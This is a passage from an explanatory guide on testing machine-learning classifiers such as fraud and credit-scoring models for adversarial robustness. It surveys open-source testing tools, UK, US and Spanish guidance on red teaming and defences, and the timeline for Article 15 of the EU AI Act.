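Several free tools cover parts of the procedure.

| Tool | Use in the test |
|---|---|
| Captum | Computes gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, SHAP and LIME for models built with PyTorch |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Runs direct attacks, including PGD and attacks that need only queries, on models from several frameworks |
| Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), from Google | Lets a tester edit an input in a browser and compare the predictions and explanations |
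| Responsible AI Toolbox, from Microsoft | Combines error analysis, explanations and counterfactuals in one dashboard |
| AI Verify, from Singapore | Runs standardised tests of an AI system against a set of governance principles |

The Responsible AI Toolbox generates its counterfactuals with DiCE, which can also run on its own. DiCE produces several different counterfactuals for each input and lets the tester choose which features may change and within what range, so the tester can easily freeze the fields that an attacker cannot change. For the fictional application, though, a tester who limited the search to two changes would have missed the attack with any tool.

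NCSC names AI Verify among the open-source tools for automated testing. It also lists CleverHans, a library for measuring vulnerability to adversarial examples, and Counterfit, which brings several attack libraries together. AESIA names ART and a similar library, Foolbox.

An officially recommended tool may no longer be maintained. Before choosing one, the team should check the date of its latest release, whether it supports the current version of the model's framework, and whether its maintainers still fix reported bugs. The report should state which version of the tool the team used.

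Running the tool on a model whose answer is known is also a useful check. The linear fraud detector has an L∞ radius of exactly 0.333 for the flagged payment, so an attack that succeeds with a budget of 0.3, or fails with 0.4, points to a mistake in the set-up.

### What official guidance recommends

NCSC makes the most direct link between explanations and security testing. In principle 2.4, it advises developers that they need to understand a model's behaviour and be able to explain it to validate the model for security or robustness. This should help them detect anomalies, predict how the model will react to inputs unlike its training data, and decide where to put rules around its output. NCSC does not name an explanation method in the principle, but recommends starting with simple, interpretable models where possible and using a neural network only if the project needs one.

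Principle 1.4, which covers the attacks, recommends red teaming, in which testers play the adversary, and automated tests throughout development, followed by a formal security review before release. Organisations without the resources for a full red-team exercise can still apply the same thinking to their design decisions. Principle 1.2 recommends that teams work out what would happen to the rest of the system if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and suggests controls outside the model, such as the fictional lender's staff review.

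NCSC presents its principles as help with decisions, not as a checklist. Neither the principles nor the voluntary NIST taxonomy sets a perturbation budget or a pass mark. In the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept because they say that depends on the application. The taxonomy is most useful at the start of a test because it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which are the parts of a threat model.

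The UK also has a voluntary code of practice for AI security. One example in Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is a fraud detector that a company builds by further training an openly available classification model on its own data. A tester should treat this as an advantage for the attacker, because the NCSC warns that an attack developed on the same base model may transfer to the finished one. The guide doesn't explain how to verify that a company has met each provision, so a team still has to define its own test.

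A non-binding guideline from AESIA gives more practical detail. One team develops the model, and another attacks it with full, partial or no knowledge of how it works. In the guideline's example of a system that decides on public aid applications, the attacking team automates its tests and reruns them whenever the developers change the model. Applicants enter their own data, as they do at the fictional lender, so the system also checks for values outside the expected range.

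AESIA's guideline also mentions explanations, but as a control against misclassification. Its example is a system that records attendance at work, where someone might wear a patterned T-shirt to be mistaken for a colleague. The developers use attributions and a second method to reduce this risk and to flag unusual behaviour on a dashboard. The guideline does not describe using attributions to search for attacks before release.

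Some of the defences AESIA recommends, such as adding randomness to inputs, need careful testing. A team that adds randomness should attack the model with gradients averaged over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues did, before counting the defence as an improvement. The UK's NCSC is similarly cautious and considers many defences specific to machine learning not yet mature or widely deployed, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

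### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which AESIA quotes in full, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses and alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

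The article does not mention explanations, so a developer could meet its requirements with direct attacks, proofs and good controls, without computing an attribution. An attribution report alone would not show that a system resists attack. Other parts of the Act concern explanations, but for different purposes. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

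The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among high-risk uses, so the fictional lender's model would fall under Article 15. A card-fraud detector like the one in the earlier examples probably would not, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

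One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared. Until there is a harmonised standard for robustness or cybersecurity, developers have to choose their own attacks, budgets and pass marks, and be ready to justify them.
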